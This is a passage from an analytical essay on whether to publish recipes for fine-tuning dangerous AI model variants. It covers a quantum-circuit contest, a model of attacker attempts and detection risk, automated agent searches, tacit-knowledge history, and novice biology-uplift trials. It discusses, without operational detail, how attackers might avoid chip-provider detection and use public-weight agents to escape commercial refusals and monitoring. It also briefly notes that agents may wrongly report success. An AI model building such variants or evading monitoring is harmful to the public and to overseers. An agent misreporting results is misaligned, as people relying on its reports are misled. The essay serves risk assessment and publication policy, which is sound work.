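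Most likely, the earlier paper supplied most of the method, and the announcement gave a leading specialist a target and a reason to work on it immediately. Proof that the goal was achievable probably helped least, because he and his colleagues had little doubt to begin with.

### The public challenge

ECDSA.Fail, the contest that Gidney mentioned, gives a rough idea of how far people got with and without the published technique. More than a hundred participants used AI agents to improve a point-addition circuit. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, reconstructed their progress from the public record. Participants first refined the starting circuit's existing method, which reduced the circuit from 2,715 qubits to about 2,002. They then adopted the technique from Google's earlier paper, as Schrottenloher had adapted it, and reached 1,168.

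All the contestants could read Google's figures from the start, but they did not get below about 2,000 qubits with the figures alone. More than half of the reduction came after they adopted the published technique. But the contest was just starting when Schrottenloher's paper appeared, so they had little time to find the technique themselves. The founder of EigenCloud, which launched the contest, claimed that two students with AI agents had reproduced about 80% of Google's result in a weekend, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. He made the claim while promoting the contest and did not distinguish what the students invented from what they found in print.

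Besides its figures, Google had published the program that checks whether a circuit works and how many resources it uses, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* describes how contestants used that program to score their AI agents' attempts. An automatic test is a great help to someone running thousands of attempts because it identifies each failure quickly and with little effort, though it doesn't suggest what to try. Google released the program so that people could trust its proof, but this also made the search easier for everyone else.

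Contest entries soon beat Google's result. The contest scored circuits by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates, and by 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reported a circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's gate limit.

The company doubleAI took Google's approach instead. According to the newsletter quantumzeitgeist, doubleAI's AI system designed a circuit that beat the contest's best score at the time, and the company published a zero-knowledge proof but withheld the design. The two researchers on the project said they lacked deep expertise in quantum computing.

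| Point-addition circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's smaller circuit, March | 1,175 | at most 2.7 million | No |
| Schrottenloher's smaller circuit, June | 1,192 | about 2.4 million | Yes |
| Contest leader, 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | Yes |
| doubleAI | 1,205 | 0.99 million | No |
| Later contest leader | 1,321 | 0.95 million | Yes |

These comparisons are approximate because, as Long and colleagues explain, the contest's task was slightly easier than the one in a real attack, and some entries may fail on inputs outside the test set. When they adapted the July leader to the requirements of a real attack, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, still below Google's figures.

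### What two months of secrecy can buy

A conventional embargo in computer security gives defenders time to install a fix before attackers learn the details. Trail of Bits describes the usual practice as a 30-day wait after a fix becomes available. Replacing elliptic curve cryptography takes far longer. Google's own target is 2029. Even the start of that year is nearly three years after its announcement, and the two months of secrecy covered about 6% of that time. Long and colleagues list later official dates. US guidance calls for sensitive federal systems to replace their digital signatures by 2031, and a draft from the standards agency NIST would disallow the old methods after 2035.

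The two months also came before anyone could use the circuits. The secret could protect people only if it lasted until an attacker had a quantum computer that could run them. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of Google's paper, puts the chance of such a machine at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2032, according to EtherWorld. A hostile government deciding whether to build one mainly needs to know how large it must be, and the circuits become essential only near the end of the project. Google published the required size because defenders needed it too.

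A short delay would be more useful if a suitable machine were about to start running. Babbush and Neven recommend some quick precautions, such as not reusing vulnerable wallet addresses, and many owners could take them within two months. But Gidney thought coercion would make a public proof foolish when a machine was that close.

How long the secret lasted depended on other people's choices as well as on the difficulty of the problem. Most attackers could not have done Schrottenloher's work themselves, and they got the circuits when he published them. Had he followed Google's request and released only a proof, they might have waited much longer. realmscape, in *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"*, quotes Drake's prediction that researchers would censor the best algorithms from then on, but Drake later co-wrote the paper on the open contest. doubleAI kept its design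 private when the best public score was about 25% worse than its own. By September, the contest's participants had reduced that gap to about 5%.

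## What a tested recipe saves

Contestants in the quantum circuit challenge knew from Google's figures how small a circuit could get, but they came close to that size only after adopting a technique Google had explained in an earlier paper. The recipe for a dangerous variant includes the same kind of explanation, covering which choices matter, which values work, what failure looks like and when to stop.

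*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) records a harmless example of working without a tested recipe. The researchers gave an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out long tasks on a computer) a small language model, one high-end chip and ten hours, and asked it to make the model better at programming. They supplied no data, code or settings. The agent's first training run used more data than it had time for, and the agent had lost almost six hours by the time the run timed out. A shorter run finished, but the trained model would not load because a file was missing. After the agent fixed this, the model solved 28.7% of the test problems, and a last run raised this to 37.3%.

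A recipe would have shown the agent from the start how much data to use, which file to add, and how much room was left for improvement. The developers' own fine-tuned versions of the models in the study average 71.5% on the same test, nearly twice the agent's final score.

A plan without results is much less useful. In the earlier example of the model that avoids the letter "e", nineteen plausible plans failed before one worked. Someone who had all twenty plans but not the results would have to run ten or eleven of them on average to find the one that worked, instead of running only that one.

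Knowing that a recipe has worked before also helps an attacker interpret a failure. If a tested recipe fails, the fault is probably in the attacker's own work, so it makes sense to look for the mistake and try again. If an untested plan fails, the attacker can't tell whether the plan is bad or they carried it out badly, and may abandon a good plan because of a bug.

Even a tested recipe doesn't always work for the next person. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment with AI agents at Anthropic. The paper points out that its best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so luck probably inflated it. A recipe can also fail because the write-up lacks details. The experiment's automated reviewer rejected any write-up that left out the training objective, the way the agent built the data, or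 a setting needed to repeat the run. Ordinary papers may omit one of these by accident, and redaction removes them deliberately.

### Fewer attempts and less exposure

In the search model, a recipe raises *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose it raises *s* from 0.2 to 0.8 (these numbers are illustrative, like the others in the model). The average number of attempts needed to succeed is 1/*s*, so it falls from 5 to 1.25. An attacker who would have kept trying until they succeeded saves 3.75 attempts on average. An attacker with time for only one attempt gains more, because their chance of success rises from 20% to 80%.

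Attempts can also expose the attacker. A company that rents out chips may notice what a customer is training, or a colleague may ask questions. Let each attempt carry a 5% chance of detection, which ends the project even if that attempt would have worked, and let *P* be the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds undetected. The next attempt escapes detection with probability 0.95. It then either succeeds, with probability *s*, or fails and leaves the attacker where they started, with the same chance *P* as before. So

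*P* = 0.95 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*P*]

and solving for *P* gives

*P* = 0.95*s* / (1 − 0.95(1 − *s*))

With *s* = 0.2, this is 0.19/0.24, or 79%. With *s* = 0.8, it is 0.76/0.81, or 94%. Other detection risks give different gains:

| Chance of detection per attempt | Success undetected, *s* = 0.2 | Success undetected, *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 79% | 94% |
| 20% | 44% | 76% |

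Someone training a small model on their own hardware is probably in the top row or above it, where the recipe hardly affects the risk of getting caught. The recipe matters more to an attacker who must rent many chips or use a company's fine-tuning service.

A recipe can also attract attackers who would not act on proof of feasibility alone. The earlier attacker with an *s* of 0.04 had no reason to start, even when certain that the goal was achievable. A recipe that raises *s* to 0.8 cuts this attacker's expected cost from 25*c* to 1.25*c*, for a prize worth 20*c*. Even a poor recipe might be enough, since any *s* above 0.05 makes an attempt worthwhile. However, an unskilled reader may not get anywhere near 0.8, because a written recipe may not convey all the necessary skill.

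### What companies spend on the search

Ordinary AI development gives some idea of how the cost of finding a recipe compares with the cost of using it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. It separated the final training runs, which produced the released models, from the experiments that prepared for them. The total comes from investor documents that journalists saw, but the cost of the final runs is Epoch AI's own estimate.

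In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) added two much smaller Chinese developers, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The last column here is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
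|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Denain and Wu reason that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could get the same results "for a fraction of the original cost". The last column is an upper limit on that saving, and probably a generous one, because the other spending includes basic research, models the companies never released, and the computing that generates artificial training data. A follower with the recipe but not the data would still have to pay for it.

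If followers save this way, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without the final runs for its Hailuo video models. It may also have had another kind of help, since Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to use in training. Denain and Wu call the evidence on catching up inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies.

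Newer totals are much larger but less informative. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2025, and its later article reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Neither figure separates experiments from final runs, and the $50 billion covers all kinds of computing.

### When each attempt is cheap

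These proportions carry over poorly to small fine-tuning jobs. Rank and colleagues put the chip rental for a ten-hour attempt at up to about $30. At that price, cutting five attempts to 1.25 saves about $110, and having to spend that much more would not stop anybody. It also saves about 38 hours of computing, which might matter slightly more.

Chip rental is only part of *c*, which also includes assembling the data and testing the result. For a dangerous variant, the testing may be the hardest part, because a model that answers every harmful question may get many of them wrong, and a layman couldn't tell. If a paper reports that experts checked the answers, a reader who repeats the recipe can skip much of the testing. The $30 figure also applies only to models with at most four billion weights, and an attempt on a model a hundred times larger costs far more.

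A tested recipe saves a competent attacker very little work when the model is small and anyone can check the behaviour in a minute, but it can save a lot when the model is large, the data is laborious to build or the result is hard to judge.

### Three meanings of "anyone could rebuild it"

Re-derivation means reaching a result independently, without the withheld material. A laboratory that keeps only the weights private may say that anyone could rebuild its variant, and this could mean that they could do it from nothing, from the fact alone, or from the fact plus the recipe. The difference can be large. Take the attacker who starts out 30% sure that the goal is achievable, and give them time for three attempts. If the goal is in fact achievable, the model gives these chances:

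| What the attacker has | Attempts before giving up | Chance of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the laboratory | 2 | 36% |
| The fact | 3 | 49% |
| The fact and the recipe | 3 | 99% |

These are the earlier *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ for one imaginary attacker. The laboratory's work would have given this attacker no help only if the attacker had a high chance of rebuilding from nothing.

People who argue that rebuilding is easy usually cite evidence from lower in the table. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 had OpenAI's paper and its smaller released versions of the model. Schrottenloher had Google's figures and an earlier paper with the key technique. In both cases, keeping the last piece secret achieved little once the others were public, but neither case shows how long the work would have taken without any of them.

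Suppose the laboratory publishes the recipe and, a month later, considers releasing the weights. The release would add at most one percentage point, because this attacker already has a 99% chance of rebuilding the variant, but 63 of those 99 points come from the laboratory's own paper. If the laboratory counts easy rebuilding as a reason to release the weights, it has to count the harm of making rebuilding easy against the paper. Otherwise it can disclose everything in two steps without ever taking responsibility for the total increase in risk.

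Easy rebuilding would be an independent reason if another group had already published an equivalent recipe, or if a team that didn't know of the work had built the same thing. A laboratory without such evidence should decide about the recipe and the weights together, and compare publishing both with publishing nothing. That comparison should include ordinary users who can download a variant but not build one, since the table leaves them out.

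### Recipes and newer models

A recipe can stay useful longer than leaked weights because a reader can apply it to a better base model (the model from which fine-tuning starts). In the search model, *V* then grows while the recipe requires no additional resources.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that fine-tuning methods transfer. Their agents developed methods on small models, and the selected ones still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But these methods made models safer, and the larger models were not a newer generation. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

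A recipe's general approach is likely to last longer than its exact values. The right size for each correction to the weights and the amount of data needed both depend partly on the model. A newer model may also need different software, like the model that would not load without an extra file. The evidence that the recipe worked comes from the old model, so on a new one the recipe is somewhere between tested and untested. If *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the average rises to 2.5 attempts, still half of what the attacker would need without help.

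The recipe becomes useless if nobody outside the developer can fine-tune the newer model. It can also fail if the new model's training makes the behaviour harder to produce, and it is unnecessary if the new model shows the behaviour without fine-tuning. A laboratory that withholds a recipe for the sake of future models is betting that none of these will happen, and the bet is safer for a general approach than for a list of settings.

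### Letting AI agents do the searching

An attacker might not need the recipe if an AI agent could find one overnight. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing this, though their aim was to correct faults in models rather than attack them. They chose ten faults in small language models that public tests can measure, such as deception and flattery. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, using Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results and code. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

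The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips. The researchers cost $150 an hour each.

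The comparison favours the agents because the humans got one try and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of about 150. Still, an attacker only needs a cheap search to end with a working method, and here it did all ten times.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This comparison did not measure the value of tested recipes, because the human ideas were untested proposals and both groups had read the same survey of published methods. In a run on flattery without the survey, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% with it. In a similar comparison, agents reached 17.1% when they could not read each other's results and 23.3% when they could. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be noise.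 If they are real, agents gain more from knowing what has worked than from a new idea.

The agents also relied heavily on published work. For flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach that built on a 2023 paper. Written guidance also helped agents in *AutoTrainess* (2026), which gave them human experience of fine-tuning as a set of written skills. These agents consistently beat agents with only a command line on the tasks from *PostTrainBench*. An automated search is therefore a poor substitute for published recipes in general, because it draws on them, but it may well be a substitute for any particular recipe.

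### How fast the advantage shrinks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) tracked how well agents do the work that the company's own researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

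This rough illustration treats these rates as *s* and assumes that a recipe would raise *s* to 0.8. For the shorter tasks, the recipe would have saved an average of 3.1 attempts in March and 0.9 in October. For the longer ones, the average saving would have fallen from 6.4 attempts to 1.6. The number of attempts saved would have fallen by 70% to 75% in seven months.

That is probably too fast. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rates may overstate how much the agents improved. The model also treats each attempt as independent, but an agent that fails a task once may fail it again for the same reason. OpenAI's tasks are also pieces of projects that people had already planned.

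Planning still seems to need people. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' research judgment, although they credit an agent with helping to find key ideas behind the latest model. A recipe supplies some of that judgment, so it may stay useful longest to people who have agents but little experience.

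The cost varies widely. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. Few criminals could sustain that spending. But a search on the scale of Chen and colleagues' experiment costs about as much as a laptop, so price is no barrier to attackers working with small models.

An attacker also needs an agent that will do the work. Developers train commercial agents to refuse harmful projects and can monitor how customers use them, so some attackers would have to rely on models with public weights. In March 2026, the best of these that Rank and colleagues tested, GLM-5, scored 13.9%, while the leading commercial agent scored 23.2%. GLM-5 was only months behind the commercial models, since the newest one in the study that was available six months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 9.9%.

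The study also found that agents do best on narrow targets. Its leading agent's average score was far below the 51.1% average of the developers' own fine-tuned models. But on one test of whether a model can operate other software, an agent raised a small Google model to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google had aimed for a model that was good at many things, while the agent had only one skill to improve. Somebody building a dangerous variant often has a similarly narrow goal, so the agents' low average scores are not very reassuring.

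### Where a recipe keeps its value

An automated search needs an automatic score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when agents do research that is hard to supervise, the results can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. An attacker would have the same trouble with a behaviour that only appears over days of work, or one that the model is supposed to hide. The agents might report success with a variant that doesn't do what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues found that even when the tests were good, methods tuned to one test did not carry over to others. A tested recipe is still valuable in these cases because somebody else has already done the slow checking.

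Researchers therefore also have reason to consider whether to publish the test itself. In the quantum case, contestants scored their agents' attempts with Google's own checking program. A paper that withholds a recipe but includes a fast, reliable test for the dangerous behaviour gives an automated searcher the part that would be hardest for it to make. But defenders want the same test to find models with that behaviour, so withholding it would make their work harder.

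Developers evidently think that knowing what works is still worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers already have excellent agents and billions of dollars. This is weak evidence, since companies guard trade secrets partly out of habit, but it counts against the idea that agents have made recipes worthless to capable groups.

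A laboratory can estimate how much time its own recipe would save attackers. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce known improvements in the speed of training a small model. Some agents get no hint, while others get a plain description of the change or an outline of the code, and the score is the share of the known speed-up that they recover. The difference in scores between the groups measures how much the written method helps an automated searcher. Before publishing, a laboratory could run the same comparison with current agents, on a harmless behaviour that is about as hard to produce as the dangerous one. If the agents without the recipe produce the behaviour within a day, withholding the recipe delays attackers with similar agents by about a day. If those agents are still failing after several weeks, withholding it delays such attackers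 much longer.

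## Who can use a written recipe

In the search model, anyone who has a recipe can carry it out. Sociologists who followed attempts to copy a technique found that people often failed because the original team relied on tacit knowledge that wasn't in the written account. If a dangerous project depends mostly on such knowledge, a tested recipe raises *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by much less than in the earlier examples.

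### Copying a laser

The best-known evidence is about a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated it in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed scientists at all of them.

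Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Go-betweens did not help, and two scientists described failing to learn from someone who knew all the particulars but had never built the laser.

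Some of the missing knowledge lay in how people arranged their equipment. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalls that anyone who had visited a working laboratory would build a frame to hold one heavy component close to the part it supplied. Someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, where the connecting wire would be too long for the laser to work. The builders didn't always know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A team that tried to follow the equations couldn't do it, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

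Not all of this knowledge was tacit, however. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always gave enough detail to prove the result but never enough to repeat it. The early articles were therefore closer to redacted papers than to tested recipes, and they are weak evidence of how far a complete recipe would get a reader. Collins also admits that the case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that few scientists had learned the skill in their training. And two laboratories, one British and one French, were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version, so very capable groups may not have needed a recipe.

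One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser. The copy failed, and they couldn't explain why, so they gave up. A tested recipe gives readers a reason to look for their own mistake, but that only helps people who know enough to find it.

### Weapons programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply the same idea to the bomb. They argue that if weapons designers died without training successors, later designers would have to repeat something like the original invention. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes two attempts to copy the American design tested in July 1945. Soviet designers took slightly longer than the Americans had, even with a sketch, measurements and a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. British designers also took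 longer, although several British scientists had worked on the original project.

Copying time is a crude measure of tacit knowledge because other things also cause delays. Soviet industry was in ruins, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The British case both helps and hurts their argument, because Britain was slow even though it had people with first-hand experience. The skill may have been spread across the several thousand staff at Los Alamos, or the time needed to produce the fissile material may have caused the delay. Their interviews with American weapons designers are better evidence. The designers had programs of up to a million lines and some of the world's fastest computers, but were emphatic that human judgement was still necessary. However, MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

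Research on biological weapons supports the same conclusion. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examines past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and finds that collecting the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Her later book of the same name draws on interviews with scientists from both countries and concludes that such programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much governments invested. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former plant in Kazakhstan, finds that a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

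Kathleen Vogel, a social scientist trained in biochemistry, has studied the analysts who assess these threats. In a 2013 talk that Patel summarised, she argued that they concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that a weapon also requires. In NC State's *The Devil's in the Details*, Vogel doubts that synthetic biology is ready for terrorists to exploit, but she also points to large gaps in knowledge about how the laboratory work is done.

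Those gaps limit the objection, because nobody can say how much protection tacit knowledge gives without knowing which steps depend on it. The failed programmes were also trying to make weapons that an army could rely on, which is much harder than making something that works once.

### Ways around missing skill

People who lack the skill to build something can sometimes buy it. While Collins was doing his research, two Canadian firms started manufacturing the laser, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. But buying equipment can create a need for new skills. Mackenzie and Spinardi mention that Iraq bought nuclear equipment very successfully and then needed time to learn to operate it. In a 2024 podcast for George Mason University, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that AI and other new technologies also create problems that take new kinds of expertise to solve.

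Someone who uses a service can rely on other people's expertise. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, stock it and step in when equipment fails, but the person who requests an experiment doesn't need their skills. Software can also coach someone through the work. According to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, junior scientists with a week's training on an AI guidance system did one procedure, and a professor could not tell their results from those of experts.

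A recipe can also replace a skill directly. A write-up that mentioned the banister rail would have saved a laboratory months of difficult machining. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) warns that such information may be particularly hazardous because it substitutes for whatever the attacker lacks.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reply bluntly that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so would-be attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard. This doesn't contradict the history of the Soviet programme, which was attempting something much harder.

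### Trials with novices

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested how far untrained people get in a laboratory with AI help. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a common three-day procedure to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. Three of the five who could use ChatGPT and the internet finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it frequently told volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

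Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial for the research organisation Active Site and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

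Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. But the AI group tended to get further through each task. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

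The group without AI is more useful for judging written recipes. These people had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and access to nearly everything on the public internet, yet 93% did not complete the core tasks. But 55% grew cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of what sociologists call tacit knowledge may therefore be missing from print but available in videos.

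The trial is less informative about what a correct recipe would do, because participants with AI had something closer to an untested plan than a tested recipe. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found that the AI models often gave wrong advice, so participants' lack of manual skill was not the only problem. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently. In a post for METR, one of the trial's organisers proposes running such trials every six months and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million.

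Few developers have results from a real laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans, and acknowledges that the trial could not capture tacit knowledge or laboratory skill. The company's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

AI helped novices much more when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. The AI models often did better by themselves, so the novices were not using them to their full ability.

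### When the recipe is code

The objection from tacit knowledge applies less to fine-tuning than to building a laser, because fine-tuning happens entirely on a computer. An article about a laser can leave out where a component was placed, but a training program has to specify every step for the computer to carry it out. If researchers release the program, the data and a list of the software versions they used, a reader has the whole procedure and can repeat it without understanding it.

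A description in prose leaves out much more. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to implement 255 published papers without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He succeeded more often when papers were easy to read and gave their hyperparameters, and when authors answered his questions, much as Collins's laboratories did better after a telephone call.

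Sometimes researchers don't realise what made their own method work. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) studied a popular algorithm that trains a program by rewarding good actions. It traced most of the algorithm's advantage over its predecessor to small details of the code that the original paper had barely mentioned or left out. A reader who had the code would have copied those details without noticing them.

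Someone can also follow a complete recipe correctly and still fail through bad luck. Henderson, Islam and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), ran one program ten times with the same settings, changing only the random numbers it started from. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the results looked as if they came from two different methods. This is close to a worst case, because training by reward is less stable than most fine-tuning.

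The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a weak barrier when researchers publish working code and data, and a moderate one when they publish only a description. Raff, an experienced researcher, could not reproduce more than a third of the papers he tried. A novice would presumably have failed with many more, though AI agents can now do some of the debugging. So withholding the code and data, as Lermen and colleagues did, makes replication harder even if the general method is obvious.

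Tacit knowledge may also matter after the attacker has the variant. Participants in the Active Site trial used models without safety classifiers, which is roughly what a variant that answers everything would offer a novice, and the models did not measurably help them finish. A user's lack of laboratory skill may prevent harm that requires laboratory work, even when the fine-tuning recipe works perfectly, but it does not prevent harm that can be done from a keyboard.

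### A state, a small group and a novice

How much a written recipe matters depends on who is reading it. Lewis and colleagues point out that even with perfect knowledge only a large, state-like actor could build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. They add that sharing an easily rediscovered finding does little harm if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, because they probably know it already or soon will. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing it can be risky, because having to rediscover it would stop many of them, even though that step is easy.

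The search model can show this for a dangerous variant, using invented numbers. Suppose a state laboratory starts out 90% sure that the variant is achievable, has a 50% chance of success per attempt (an *s* of 0.5), values success at 1,000 times the cost of an attempt and has time for ten attempts. The skilled small group is the earlier attacker with time for three attempts, who starts out 30% sure with an *s* of 0.2. A written description raises the group's *s* to 0.5, and code and data raise it to 0.8. The lone novice is as unsure as the group, has the same time and values success equally, but has an *s* of only 0.01. A description raises the novice's *s* to 0.1, and code and data raise it to 0.5. The table gives the chance that each ends up with the variant if it is achievable.

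| Attacker | Nothing | The fact | Written description | Description, code and data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 100% |
| Skilled small group | 36% | 49% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Lone novice | 0% | 0% | 27% | 88% | 100% |

The state laboratory gets the variant whatever the researchers publish, though a recipe or the weights would save it some time. Knowing that the variant is feasible may matter more to the laboratory's leaders than to its scientists, because it can make a project seem worth funding. Lewis and colleagues give the example of Japan, which took other countries' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and developed its own. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research shows that money doesn't guarantee competence, so a rich but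 badly run programme may belong in the second row.

The skilled small group gains something from knowing that a method works and much more from a description of it. The group can fill in missing details, so withholding the code makes only a modest difference. It is also better able than a novice to use a variant meant to help with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There is still little direct evidence of how much AI helps such people in a laboratory, and METR warns in its post that trials with experts will be substantially harder to run.

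A lone novice gains nothing from proof of feasibility alone, because an attempt still isn't worth making. Code and data help a great deal, and so do the weights if the novice can pay for a computer that runs them. The difference between prose and working code matters more to the novice than to any other reader.

The total effect depends on how many attackers of each kind there are. If ten small groups and 1,000 novices wanted the variant, a written description would lead to about five more successes among the groups and about 270 among the novices, even though it helps each novice less. If the only attacker were one state laboratory, the description would add almost nothing. The number of novices who would try is unknown and could be tiny, but anyone who ignores them when deciding whether to publish is assuming that none would try.

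A written description that only experts can use may still help novices. Collins found that nobody could pass on the skill of building a laser without having built one, but a skilled group that follows a written description can share the finished variant by uploading its weights, without teaching anyone how to make it.

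## The H5N1 flu papers and two other disputes in biology

A written description usually helps a skilled group more than the news that something works, so one compromise is to announce a result and withhold the description. The best-known attempt involved two 2011 papers on a bird flu virus that scientists had made transmissible between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details readers would need to repeat the experiments. Four months later it reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full.

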